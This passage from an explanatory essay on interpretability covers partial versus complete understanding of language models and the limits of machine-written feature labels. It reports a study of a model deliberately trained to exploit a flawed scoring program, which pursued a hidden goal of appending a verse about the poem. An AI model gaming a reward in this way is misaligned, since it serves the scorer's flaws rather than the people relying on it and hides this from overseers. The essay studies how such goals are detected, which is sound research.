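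Nanda, who worked out how a small network adds on a circle, now aims for partial understanding. Late in 2025, he and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose problems that matter for AI safety and judge a method by whether it helps with a measurable task. This guards against elegant explanations that are useless or wrong, and it lets them use any method that works, including reading what a model writes.

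*The pragmatic interpretability trap* accepts that such methods can be useful but argues that being useful is not the same as providing understanding. A tool that reliably warns when a model is about to give a dishonest answer lets people predict one thing about the model. By the working definition, this gives them some understanding of the model, at that level of detail, though they may still be unable to say when the tool will fail.

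People who still aim to fully reverse engineer language models think a complete account would be worth having even for a weak model. The OpenAI researcher compared a readable version of GPT-3 or GPT-4 to a gift from aliens. Such a version would be extremely valuable for developing a theory of intelligence, even if nobody could build a larger model.

Completeness also matters in practice, because a partial explanation can show that a mechanism exists but rarely that one doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring program. One flaw was that the program gave high scores to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. A feature related to the program's flaws was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried, but in only one of 100 matching texts that weren't formatted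 as conversations. Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability of the extra verse from 48% to 12%. Partial understanding was enough here, but Lindsey and colleagues knew that the model had a hidden goal and roughly what it was. If they had found nothing suspicious in an ordinary model, a hidden goal might still have been in the corrections or the attention patterns.

### Explanations written by machines

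A person who spent one minute reading examples of each feature would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, to label 30 million features. Language models can label features much faster, and Ameisen and colleagues already use them to score how interpretable their features are. These scores rise as the substitute gets larger. But a high score is another model's rating, and people may not agree with it.

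People can check some of the labels, but this is difficult. Arithmetic is unusual because researchers can test a feature on every possible case. Ameisen and colleagues did this for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they had made many mistakes when they labelled the features from examples of text. For instance, they had thought that one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it stood for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 7 + 8. They expected such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusing a request, where nobody can list every case. A person who checks a machine's label by reading the same few examples could easily approve the same mistake.

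Checking a random sample of labels on new cases would help. If a person tests 300 labels and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. But with 30 million labels, nearly 300,000 could still be wrong, including an important one.

Some newer systems skip the labels and answer questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which part of the answer. Such a system might report that a model was thinking about being tested when the activations contain no such thought. The false report would sound as convincing as a true one, so people have to test it by its consequences. If they suppress the supposed thought and the model behaves as before, the report was probably wrong or described something that doesn't matter.

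AI systems could therefore greatly reduce the work of finding explanations, because a good circuit is often far harder to find than to test on given inputs. But people would still have to learn the explanations themselves. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, in passing, that it may one day be enough for features to be interpretable to AI. A person could then get reliable answers from an AI system about what a network will do, but the understanding would be in the AI system, and she would have to decide how far to trust a second network that she can't explain either.
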